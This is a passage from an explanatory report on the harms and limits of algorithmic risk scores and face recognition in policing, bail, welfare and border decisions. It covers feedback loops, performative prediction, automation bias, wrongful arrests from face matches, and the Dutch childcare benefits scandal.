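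The loop is much weaker when residents' reports make up a large part of the data, because people report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the formula in Ensign and colleagues gives district B 53.6 percent of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 52.4 percent. This result assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally reliably, which the researchers doubt. The danger is therefore greatest for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly find by looking.

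Ensign and colleagues also propose a repair that doesn't require changing the forecasting software. If a district gets 90 percent of the patrols, the force discards the records of 90 percent of the crimes its officers discover there, then retrains the model on the rest of the data. In their simulations of PredPol on Oakland data, this brought the average split of patrols close to the true ratio of crime.

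### Predictions that change the outcome

Extra patrols change the record of crime, but a score can also change the event it is meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general theory. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when an institution uses a model with parameters θ. The model's real error is then

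PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case with its outcome, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and E is the average. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases, so a low error on last year's data does not guarantee a low error after the bank starts using the model.

The paper's biased-coin example can be restated in terms of lending. At ordinary interest rates, half of a bank's applicants default 60 percent of the time and the other half 40 percent. The bank charges more to applicants with high risk scores, and for every point by which its prediction exceeds 50 percent, the extra interest adds a quarter of a point to the default rate. Its first model predicts 60 percent for the riskier group. The bank raises that group's interest rate, and 62.5 percent default. It retrains the model, which now predicts 62.5 percent, and the default rate rises to 63.1 percent.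 The process settles at 63.3 percent, where further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. The bank's predictions are now exactly right and an audit would find no fault with them, but acting on them has raised the group's default rate by 3.3 percentage points.

A bank that knew about this effect and wanted only to minimize its squared error would make matters worse by predicting 70 percent, which would raise the default rate to 65 percent. Its error would be smaller because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict.

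Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the penalty function is smooth and bowl-shaped enough (strongly convex) and if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. Without these conditions, it may never converge.

Some predictions turn out wrong because people act on them, and this is often the purpose. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness early enough to prevent it. A warning that works will then look like a false alarm in the records. Treatment can also distort a model trained on past patients. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) describe an algorithm that found a lower risk of readmission among asthma patients. Their risk was lower because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the score might stop providing that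 care.

### Whether human review corrects errors

Institutions often answer such worries by saying that a person makes the final decision. This protects people only if the reviewer notices when the score is wrong. Reviewers may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains that researchers often measure this bias by counting the correct judgments people abandon after receiving wrong advice.

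Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person identified a military target in a hypothetical scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to bias than the public and better at judging when to trust the algorithm. The researchers think military education may explain the difference, but they did not assign it at random and say they cannot prove this.

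The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Professionals doing their usual work may behave differently from volunteers in an experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer.

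The best field evidence comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomized whether the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. The judge decided 943 cases without the recommendation and 948 with it. Because the two groups of defendants were alike, the same share of each would have behaved if released. Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's cancels out that unknown share, so selective labels do not bias the comparison.

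Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70 to 75.5 percent but did not change the judge's error rate. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse, with cash bail imposed on more people who would have caused no trouble. The judge therefore corrected some of the score's errors.

A recommendation can have a larger effect when it has political backing. Kentucky's judges already knew whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk when a 2011 law recommended releasing the first two groups without money bail. McKay reports a study by the economist Alex Albright, who compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it. Lenient decisions rose by 50 percent below the cut-off and did not change above it, although the scores were the same as before. Albright's explanation is that judges could now share the blame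 for a bad release with the legislature.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this literature and find modest effects, frequent overrides and no sign that judges rely too much on scores. In Virginia, a sentencing tool lost influence over time. But overrides do not always improve decisions. Judges there gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool advised. Another study in the review examined 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm, while the weaker ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a factor that predicted little.

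There is also a technical reason to doubt that the Dane County result would hold over years of routine use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) examines trials that randomize case by case, in which one person decides some cases with the algorithm and some without. If people agree with an algorithm more often as they use it more, such a trial underestimates the algorithm's effect, and a longer trial underestimates it more.

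### Scores that people cannot contest

People who are scored have the strongest reason to check their scores, but they are often the last to learn of them. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) describes Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old in Chicago with no record of violence. A police algorithm had put him on a list of people at risk of involvement in violent crime, and he found out only when an officer came to his door with a warning.

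Even people who know about a score need to see the data and the method behind it to challenge it. Kentucky's bail score assigned points for the answers to 12 questions, and a lawyer could add them up by hand. A defendant with 14 points was high risk. If one of those points was for having no verified means of support, proof of a job would have lowered the score to 13 and, under the 2011 law, produced a recommendation of release without money bail. The workings of COMPAS are proprietary, so defendants it scores have no such opportunity. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues cite research showing that errors in criminal histories had produced wrong COMPAS scores and that defendants could not correct the information COMPAS used.

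Even with access to the inputs, nobody can disprove the forecast itself. A rejected borrower cannot show that they would have repaid the loan, because they never received it.

### The argument against a whole class of uses

*Against Predictive Optimization*, the full paper behind the 47-application study described earlier, defines its target as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. This definition excludes patrol forecasts, because they concern places, and models that imitate the past judgments of human graders.

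Its argument starts from what developers promise: accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Four of its seven objections concern proxy labels, shifting populations, limits to prediction and unequal errors. The other three concern what happens after the prediction:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because of poor grades and the other because of a move to another city. Tutoring would help only the first.
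- People need a real chance to contest decisions, and explanations and appeals cost money.
- People adapt to the score. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people need a beating to send them a message, and a sensible defendant will say no.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that developers cannot fix these flaws without giving up what makes the product attractive. A bank, for example, could run experiments to learn how its decisions affect borrowers, but it would have to wait years for the loans to mature and could no longer just use a model trained on old records. The researchers expect new applications to have the same flaws, because the flaws come from steps that every such system needs. They conclude that these uses should be presumed illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise, with a higher bar when the stakes are severe or people have no alternative. Their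 suggested replacements include simple published criteria and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

The argument is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on developers, but it is weaker as a finding about the whole class of systems. By the paper's own grading, the evidence is partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of objection and application. The paper plausibly attributes this to secrecy and a lack of research, but the size of many of the flaws is still unknown. An institution that gives up a flawed score must also find another way to decide, which has its own flaws.

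### Compared with human judgment

In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, Michael Inzlicht argues against Narayanan and Kapoor's book that human judgments are also biased and inconsistent, and that simple scoring rules have outperformed them for decades. Researchers found racial bias in the health-cost algorithm and largely removed it by changing what the algorithm was trained to predict, but nobody knows how to correct a biased official in a comparable way. Inzlicht also objects to deciding parole by lottery, though *Against Predictive Optimization* itself says that lotteries may not suit decisions such as bail.

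Experiments partly support Inzlicht. An earlier study had found that laypeople predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated that study and got nearly the same result, but algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets. The difference was largest when participants did not learn after each answer whether they had been right, and judges seldom get feedback that quickly.

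The most cited estimate of what better predictions could achieve comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm on past bail cases and simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest. Crime could fall by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or jailing could fall by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. Racial disparities would also shrink. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute the gain to two patterns in judges' decisions. Judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk, and stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the most dangerous.

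These figures depend on several assumptions. The first concerns selective labels, since nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Some of the people a strict judge jailed therefore resemble people a lenient judge released, and the outcomes of those released can stand in for the missing ones. There is no such comparison for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how much riskier these defendants were than their records suggested.

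The researchers also had to assume that judges and the algorithm were pursuing the same goal. This assumption was more plausible because the law told judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. But "crime" in the headline figures mainly means failing to appear in court, so a judge who cared more about violence might look mistaken by that measure while acting reasonably. The researchers checked for this and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime.

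The hardest assumption to defend is that courts would follow the algorithm. The simulation replaces the judge's ranking completely, but real judges receive a score and often override it. In Dane County, the score changed few decisions and improved none of the measured error rates. That score was also simpler than Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm and, when used alone, did worse than the judge, so a court cannot assume that the product it buys would deliver the simulated gains. The simulation also does not account for defendants who behave differently once release depends on a score.

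In a later reanalysis summarized by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the economist Ashesh Rambachan used the same data but made weaker assumptions about what judges want. Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing those judges' decisions with an algorithm's where the mistakes occur gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether to replace all decisions depended on how much society minds jailing people compared with missed court dates and new offences.

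## Face recognition in policing and public surveillance

A face match is easier to check than a forecast of reoffending, because a good alibi can disprove it. Police have still jailed people on wrong matches that a basic check would have exposed. The risk of this depends on how accurate the software is, how many faces it searches, and what officers do with the result.

### From a photograph to a name

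The software first finds a face in an image and straightens it. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers, typically several hundred of them. Developers train the network so that two photographs of one person produce similar templates and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. To compare two faces, the system computes a similarity score from their templates a and b, often the cosine of the angle between them:

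s(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 when the templates point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Vendors rescale it differently, so a score of 0.64 means different things in different products. It does not mean there is a 64 percent chance that the faces belong to the same person.

The simplest use of face recognition is one-to-one comparison. A passport gate, for example, compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph and opens if the similarity score is above a threshold. Police mostly compare one face with many. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes three ways UK forces do this.

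In a retrospective search, police take an image of a suspect from a security camera, a phone or social media and compare it with the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The system lists the most similar faces. An operator checks the list and passes any likely match to the investigating officers.

In a live search, cameras compute a template for everyone who walks past and compare it with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If a match score exceeds the threshold, the system alerts nearby officers, who compare the two faces and decide whether to stop the person. In an operator-initiated search, an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches for that face on the spot.

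### How a longer list produces more false alerts

Let f be the false match rate, the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people in a single comparison. The chance that it correctly rejects one stranger on the watchlist is 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that it rejects all N people on the list is (1 − f)^N. The chance that an innocent passer-by triggers at least one false alert is therefore

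1 − (1 − f)^N

With a false match rate of one in a million, which sounds excellent, the results are as follows:

| People on the watchlist | Passers-by who trigger a false alert | Per 100,000 passers-by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 995 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9,516 |

Suppose that 20 of the 100,000 people are on the list of 10,000 and that the system spots 18 of them. Officers would receive about 1,013 alerts, and fewer than 2 percent would be right. For about 95 percent to be right, the false match rate would have to be one in a billion. Raising the threshold lowers that rate but makes the system miss more people who are on the list.

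The same calculation gives worse results for retrospective searches. If one comparison in a million produced a false match, a search of 16.5 million records would return 16 or 17 wrong faces on average, whether or not the suspect was in the database.

Modern software has a false match rate well below one in a million. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested NeoFace, which South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) use. At a threshold of 0.6, about one passer-by in 60,000 triggered a false alert with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and about one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. The tenfold rise matches the formula, and both results imply a false match rate of roughly one in 60 million.

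### Who gets the false matches

The formula uses one false match rate for everybody, but in real software the rate varies between demographic groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition, reported in 2019 that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Large gaps remain in newer systems. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists finding about the top-performing system of March 2025. For every false positive among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, the system produced 358 among West African women over 65.

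That figure is a ratio between two extreme groups, so even the higher rate may still be tiny. But the chance of a false alert grows with the length of the watchlist. If the false match rate is one in a million for one group and one in 10,000 for another, a list of 10,000 people will trigger false alerts for 1 percent of the first group and 63 percent of the second. The second figure assumes that the people on the list are similar in age, sex and origin to the passers-by, since the software most often confuses people who share those traits. The makeup of the list therefore affects who gets stopped by mistake.

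The most important British test concerns the database that every force searches. For the Home Office, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) evaluated its software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. The key measure was the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return somebody. At one of the lower threshold settings, the rates were:

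| Group | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At this setting, about 99 of every 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database would return wrong candidates. A thousand such searches for white people would usually return none. The average for Black people understates the rate for Black women, which is about 25 times the rate for Black men.

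Choosing a threshold is partly a decision about fairness. In the 2023 test of NeoFace, the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at 0.6, but at lower settings Black people triggered more false alerts than others. A police force that lowers the threshold to get more leads may create an inequality that the software did not show at 0.6.

The Home Office made the Cognitec results public in December 2025, a week after the data protection regulator, the ICO, found out about them. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing not to have been told earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Essex Police also paused its live facial recognition deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according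 to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

Even if face recognition had equal error rates across groups, some groups could still be searched more than others, because officers choose whom to scan. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) relays figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and the Guardian published. South Wales officers used their phones to scan 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, including two children under 10. Ethnic minority people made up 24 percent of those selected, but about 7 percent of the local population and 11 percent of people arrested. The 24 percent represents only about 65 people, and some of the gap may reflect whom officers encounter. The force said the figures raised concerns about disproportionality and that it was reviewing its approach.

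### What British inspectors found

The Home Office responded to the Cognitec results by relying on people to catch the software's mistakes. Its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* reported that police were confident that training and established procedures protected the public from the bias. The department also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the matter.

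The inspectorate's findings on retrospective searches, published in November 2026, undercut that confidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Some did too little to corroborate a match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they acted inappropriately. Inspectors also confirmed that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

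Some users also uploaded blurred images or images containing several faces, which made a reliable match less likely. The software was also searching custody photographs that police should have deleted. CaraComp adds that officers did not always record their searches. Without a record, a person who becomes a suspect because of a wrong match has little chance of finding out why.

UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match. That figure doesn't show how often the searches succeeded, because a large database contains many lookalikes and a lower match threshold would raise the percentage without identifying more offenders. Measuring success would require counting how many searches led to the right person and how many led officers to question the wrong one.

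Human checking is also difficult here because the software picks out the most similar faces from millions, so even when the true suspect is absent, the operator sees people who look like that suspect. An untrained operator may take the resemblance as confirmation. Pete Fussey, a professor at the University of Southampton and former police adviser, pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, but the inspectors had found investigators accepting the computer's suggestions uncritically.

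### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, counts at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them involving Black people, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). This count is a minimum because it can include a case only if someone discovers that a face search led police to the suspect, and defendants often have no way to know.

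The best-known case began with a theft of watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. Police ran a blurry still from security video through a face search, and the results included an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. A detective put the photograph in a lineup and showed the lineup to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. The contractor picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested Williams at home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours.

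The lineup added very little to the software's match, because the software had searched for somebody who resembled the man in the video and the contractor then noticed the same resemblance. An independent check would have been to find out where Williams was at the time, or whether anything else linked him to the shop.

Sometimes the available evidence contradicts the match. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after using face recognition in a public lewdness case. In *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, Williams told The Chief that he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man police wanted was 5 feet 6.

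A federal court in Kentucky has ruled on how far police can rely on a face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check. Osorio accuses the detective, Ryan Kilmer of the Florence Police Department, of relying solely on a face match, although the department's policy allows matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

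In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established rights. Meredith wrote that there was good reason to think Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant after a full explanation of how the identification was made.

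The ruling is not a final verdict, so Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, may still win. A district court's decision also does not bind other courts, and this one does not settle what counts as corroboration. A rule that forbids arrests on a match alone might not have protected Robert Williams, because the Detroit detective could have cited the contractor's choice as corroboration. A stronger rule would require evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance.

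### The New York audit

New York's written police policy has for some time rightly treated a match as a lead and not as probable cause for an arrest. The department's official policy document, NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), describes comparing images with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs, along with human analysis and further investigation. In *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), the Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, asked the police inspector general in August 2025 to investigate breaches of the policy.

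The city's Department of Investigation has since reported on the searches and made 17 recommendations. The police Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face recognition analyses in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review, according to CaraComp, which cites the local news site Patch. Police investigators also broke department policy by using photographs of well-known people in place of photographs of suspects.

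A face recognition search cannot reliably identify a suspect from a photograph of someone else. If a witness thinks a thief looks like a certain actor and an officer searches with the actor's picture, the software will accurately find people who resemble the actor, but its scores will not measure how closely they resemble the thief. Laboratory accuracy tests do not measure such errors because they use photographs of the person being sought.

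Supervisors could not have caught errors in the 8,000 or 9,000 searches they never reviewed. The audit does not establish that these searches produced wrong results, and many may have been harmless or correct.

### What police gain

Police have good reasons to want face recognition. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study which found that identifying a suspect took about fourteen days without a retrospective search and typically minutes with one. The factsheet also describes the case of Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police searched with security camera images, including some from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. A court gave him a life sentence in 2021.

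Such cases show that face searches can solve serious crimes quickly, but not how often they do, because police choose which cases to publicise. The fourteen-day comparison also leaves out wrong identifications, which the software speeds up too.

The evidence on live searches is more systematic. POST reports that the Met's live deployments in 2024–25 produced 2,077 alerts and led to 962 arrests. Of the alerts, 2,067 were correct, a precision of 99.5 percent, far above the 2 percent in the worked example. The software's false match rate is much lower than one in a million, and the force can put its cameras where it expects to find wanted people.

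A smaller trial in Croydon, south London, used cameras that police switched on and monitored remotely. The Met announced that the system had scanned almost half a million people and given one false alert. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that nobody outside the force could verify this, because the Met had not released the full evaluation.

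The error rate of a face recognition system depends on whether errors are divided by faces scanned or by arrests. Bot Mutiny reports that Western Australia's police scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts. That is about one error for every 153,000 faces, which matters to people walking past the camera, or about one for every 14 arrests, which matters to anyone judging whether the police work was worthwhile. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

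None of these figures measures how many wanted people the cameras missed. In November 2025, a live system at the Welsh port of Holyhead scanned 2,038 faces over three days against a watchlist of 1,942 people, at a threshold of 0.64. It produced no alerts, according to *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*. Perhaps nobody on the list passed the cameras, or perhaps somebody did and the software missed them. To measure misses, a force has to send volunteers whose faces are on the list past the cameras, as testers do.

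Arrest totals also don't show what would have happened without the cameras. Police might have found some of those 962 people soon afterwards by other means, and the officers who staffed the cameras could have done other work. A fair estimate of the benefit would compare similar areas with and without cameras, and count crimes solved or prevented as well as arrests.

Narayanan's objection to mass surveillance would still apply if face recognition became more accurate. Guariglia (2025) takes the same position in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. A live camera has to scan thousands of people who are not suspected of anything to find one who is, and the same software could follow people across a city, for example to a protest or a clinic.

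### Growth since 2022

British police now run far more face recognition searches than they did when ChatGPT appeared. They ran over 250,000 retrospective searches in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, and 291,341 in the year to March 2026. Wilding and Milmo's *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* describes an earlier investigation, which found that searches of the national database had increased by 330 percent in a single year. The database includes many people who were never charged.

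Live use has grown even faster. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) describes an analysis by the consultancy Leapwise of every deployment in England and Wales up to late September 2025. Police had used live face recognition 613 times since 2015, 463 of them in 2024 and 2025. The cameras had scanned 13.3 million faces, counting people again each time they passed. Ten forces had used the technology by then, and POST counts 13 of the 43 forces as users by March 2026.

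The inspectorate encouraged this expansion. In 2025 it urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and recommended that they check images against the available databases before closing any investigation. By November 2026 its inspectors were warning that some officers did not understand what the results meant. They also found no comprehensive law governing the technology, whereas the EU already restricts police use of live face recognition in public places. A week earlier the government had announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

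British officials did pay attention to face recognition. A national laboratory tested it, the data regulator audited police forces, and the inspectorate examined their searches. But most of this scrutiny came after police were running hundreds of thousands of searches a year, and the promised law came even later.

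## Risk scoring in welfare and border control

Welfare offices and border agencies often require applicants to prove that they are entitled to benefits or a visa, whereas a police officer who arrests someone on a false face match eventually has to produce evidence. A risk score can therefore harm applicants even if it only triggers a check.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96 percent for those on low incomes. The tax authority's benefits office pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so a parent who has made a mistake can end up in debt to the state. From 2011 the office focused increasingly on fraud, partly because of political pressure, which grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

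In 2013 the office began using a learned "risk classification model". *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a later report by the country's data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reconstructs how it worked. The office trained the model on past applications that were known to be correct or incorrect. The resulting scorecard gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. The points added up to a score between 0 and 1. Each month staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand, though the office told investigators that in principle it checked everything above 0.8. Staff could not see which indicators had raised a score. During a check, the office could withhold payment and demand documents.

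One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Being a foreigner raised the score, though not by enough to trigger a check on its own. Citizenship was a poor proxy for eligibility, because foreigners who live in the country lawfully may also claim the benefit, and the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The regulator found the practice unlawful and discriminatory. The office dropped the indicator in October 2018, but only because retraining had shown that it no longer helped predict errors.

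The government argued that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) rightly rejects this, since a score that depends on whether someone is Dutch depends on nationality.

Staff also searched for fraud by nationality without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Even if all the original suspicions were sound, staff investigated more than 97 percent of these people only because of their nationality.

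### What happened to the families

For many parents, the repayment demands that followed the investigation mattered more than the investigation itself. According to Amnesty International, the office could reclaim everything it had paid because of a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share of the costs. The sum could easily reach tens of thousands of euros. If the office had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, it also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether this was true. Parents with that second label could not repay in instalments. Poorer parents often owed more because they had received more, and some families lost their homes.

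Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, so they had no practical way to appeal. The office also had a reason not to look hard for innocent explanations, because it had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection.

The learned model was probably a small part of this. At 100 applications a month, it would have flagged about 7,000 cases for staff in six years, and not all of those parents would have lost their benefits. The number may be higher if many applications scored above 0.8. Either way, the rule that a family lost the whole benefit over one missing signature did not come from the model.

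The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared the model with the office's other methods, using data on everyone who received the benefit in 2014 and 2018. Its account, published by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, gives odds ratios for people of foreign descent. An odds ratio divides one group's odds of selection by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means the odds are equal.

| Process | How it selected people | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
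|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | Learned model | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| "High allowance, high risk" | Fixed rule | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Organised-fraud team | Staff, acting on tips | 16.1 | (closed) |
| "Intent or gross negligence" | Label added to a case | 7.0 | 5.1 |

If half of all applicants were of foreign descent, an odds ratio of 8.4 would mean that 89 of every 100 people selected were of foreign descent. For the organised-fraud team, the figure would be 94. That team's ratio could be higher partly because it mostly pursued childcare providers, whose customers may share a background. But the table does not support the idea that the office would have been fair without machine learning.

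These ratios do not adjust for income or real differences in how often people made mistakes. The institute therefore treated them as grounds for presuming discrimination, which the tax authority would have to disprove in each case.

### How it came out, and how many people it harmed

A childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was keeping a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities. A nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin, lost their benefits. These complaints led to the regulator's investigation, according to the tax publisher Nextens. RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw also investigated together and reported that the tax authority might have used second nationalities to decide whose benefits to stop.

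The tax authority misled the regulator in July 2017, when it wrote that it had no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits office admitted in April 2019 that this was incorrect or incomplete. A parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, according to the technology magazine Computable.

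Nobody has a reliable count of the victims, and the available figures don't show how many families the model selected. By October 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received at least €30,000. But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that an investigation by the newspaper NRC found the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and the extra cases delayed help for the real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

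The repair work was still under way in late 2026. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that one foundation was settling about 300 claims for additional compensation a month, but needed to settle at least 675 a month to meet the government's target for the end of 2027. Officials had also promised to review the cases of victims' children taken into care, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) found that the review was on hold. In a ruling published on 25 November, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children. Members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have asked the government about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

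### Fixed rules that failed in similar ways

Some of the best-known failures of automated welfare systems involved no machine learning. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. The software would assume an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, and calculate that the government had overpaid. The person then had to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

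The calculation was wrong because it used average income as a proxy for actual income. The Australian government conceded in a 2019 court case that debts calculated this way were unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund 470,000 of them, worth A$721 million.

The Dutch agency that pays student grants also used fixed rules to find students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while living with their parents. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) calls the system discriminatory. The agency gave more risk points to younger students, to those in vocational education and to those registered close to their parents' address. None of these rules used origin, but together they selected students with a migration background far more often than other students. Journalists exposed this in 2023 after lawyers noticed how many of their clients had a migration background.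 The government apologised and set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 students.

A fixed rule is easier to inspect than a learned model because anyone who has it can work through it by hand. That helps only if the agency discloses the rule. A law limited to machine learning would cover neither of these schemes.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid such failures. Its welfare department wanted a model, Smart Check, that would flag fewer applicants for investigation, find a higher share of faulty applications and treat vulnerable groups fairly. When journalists asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city provided them immediately. In the Rotterdam case and others, reporters had fought for more than a year to get such material.

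Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs the trial. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them gender, origin or another legally protected characteristic. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine-learning model whose workings people can inspect. It sent applications scoring above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city trained the model on earlier investigations, which caseworkers had labelled "investigation worthy" or not. The city admitted that these labels were partly subjective.

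The first version gave the following results:

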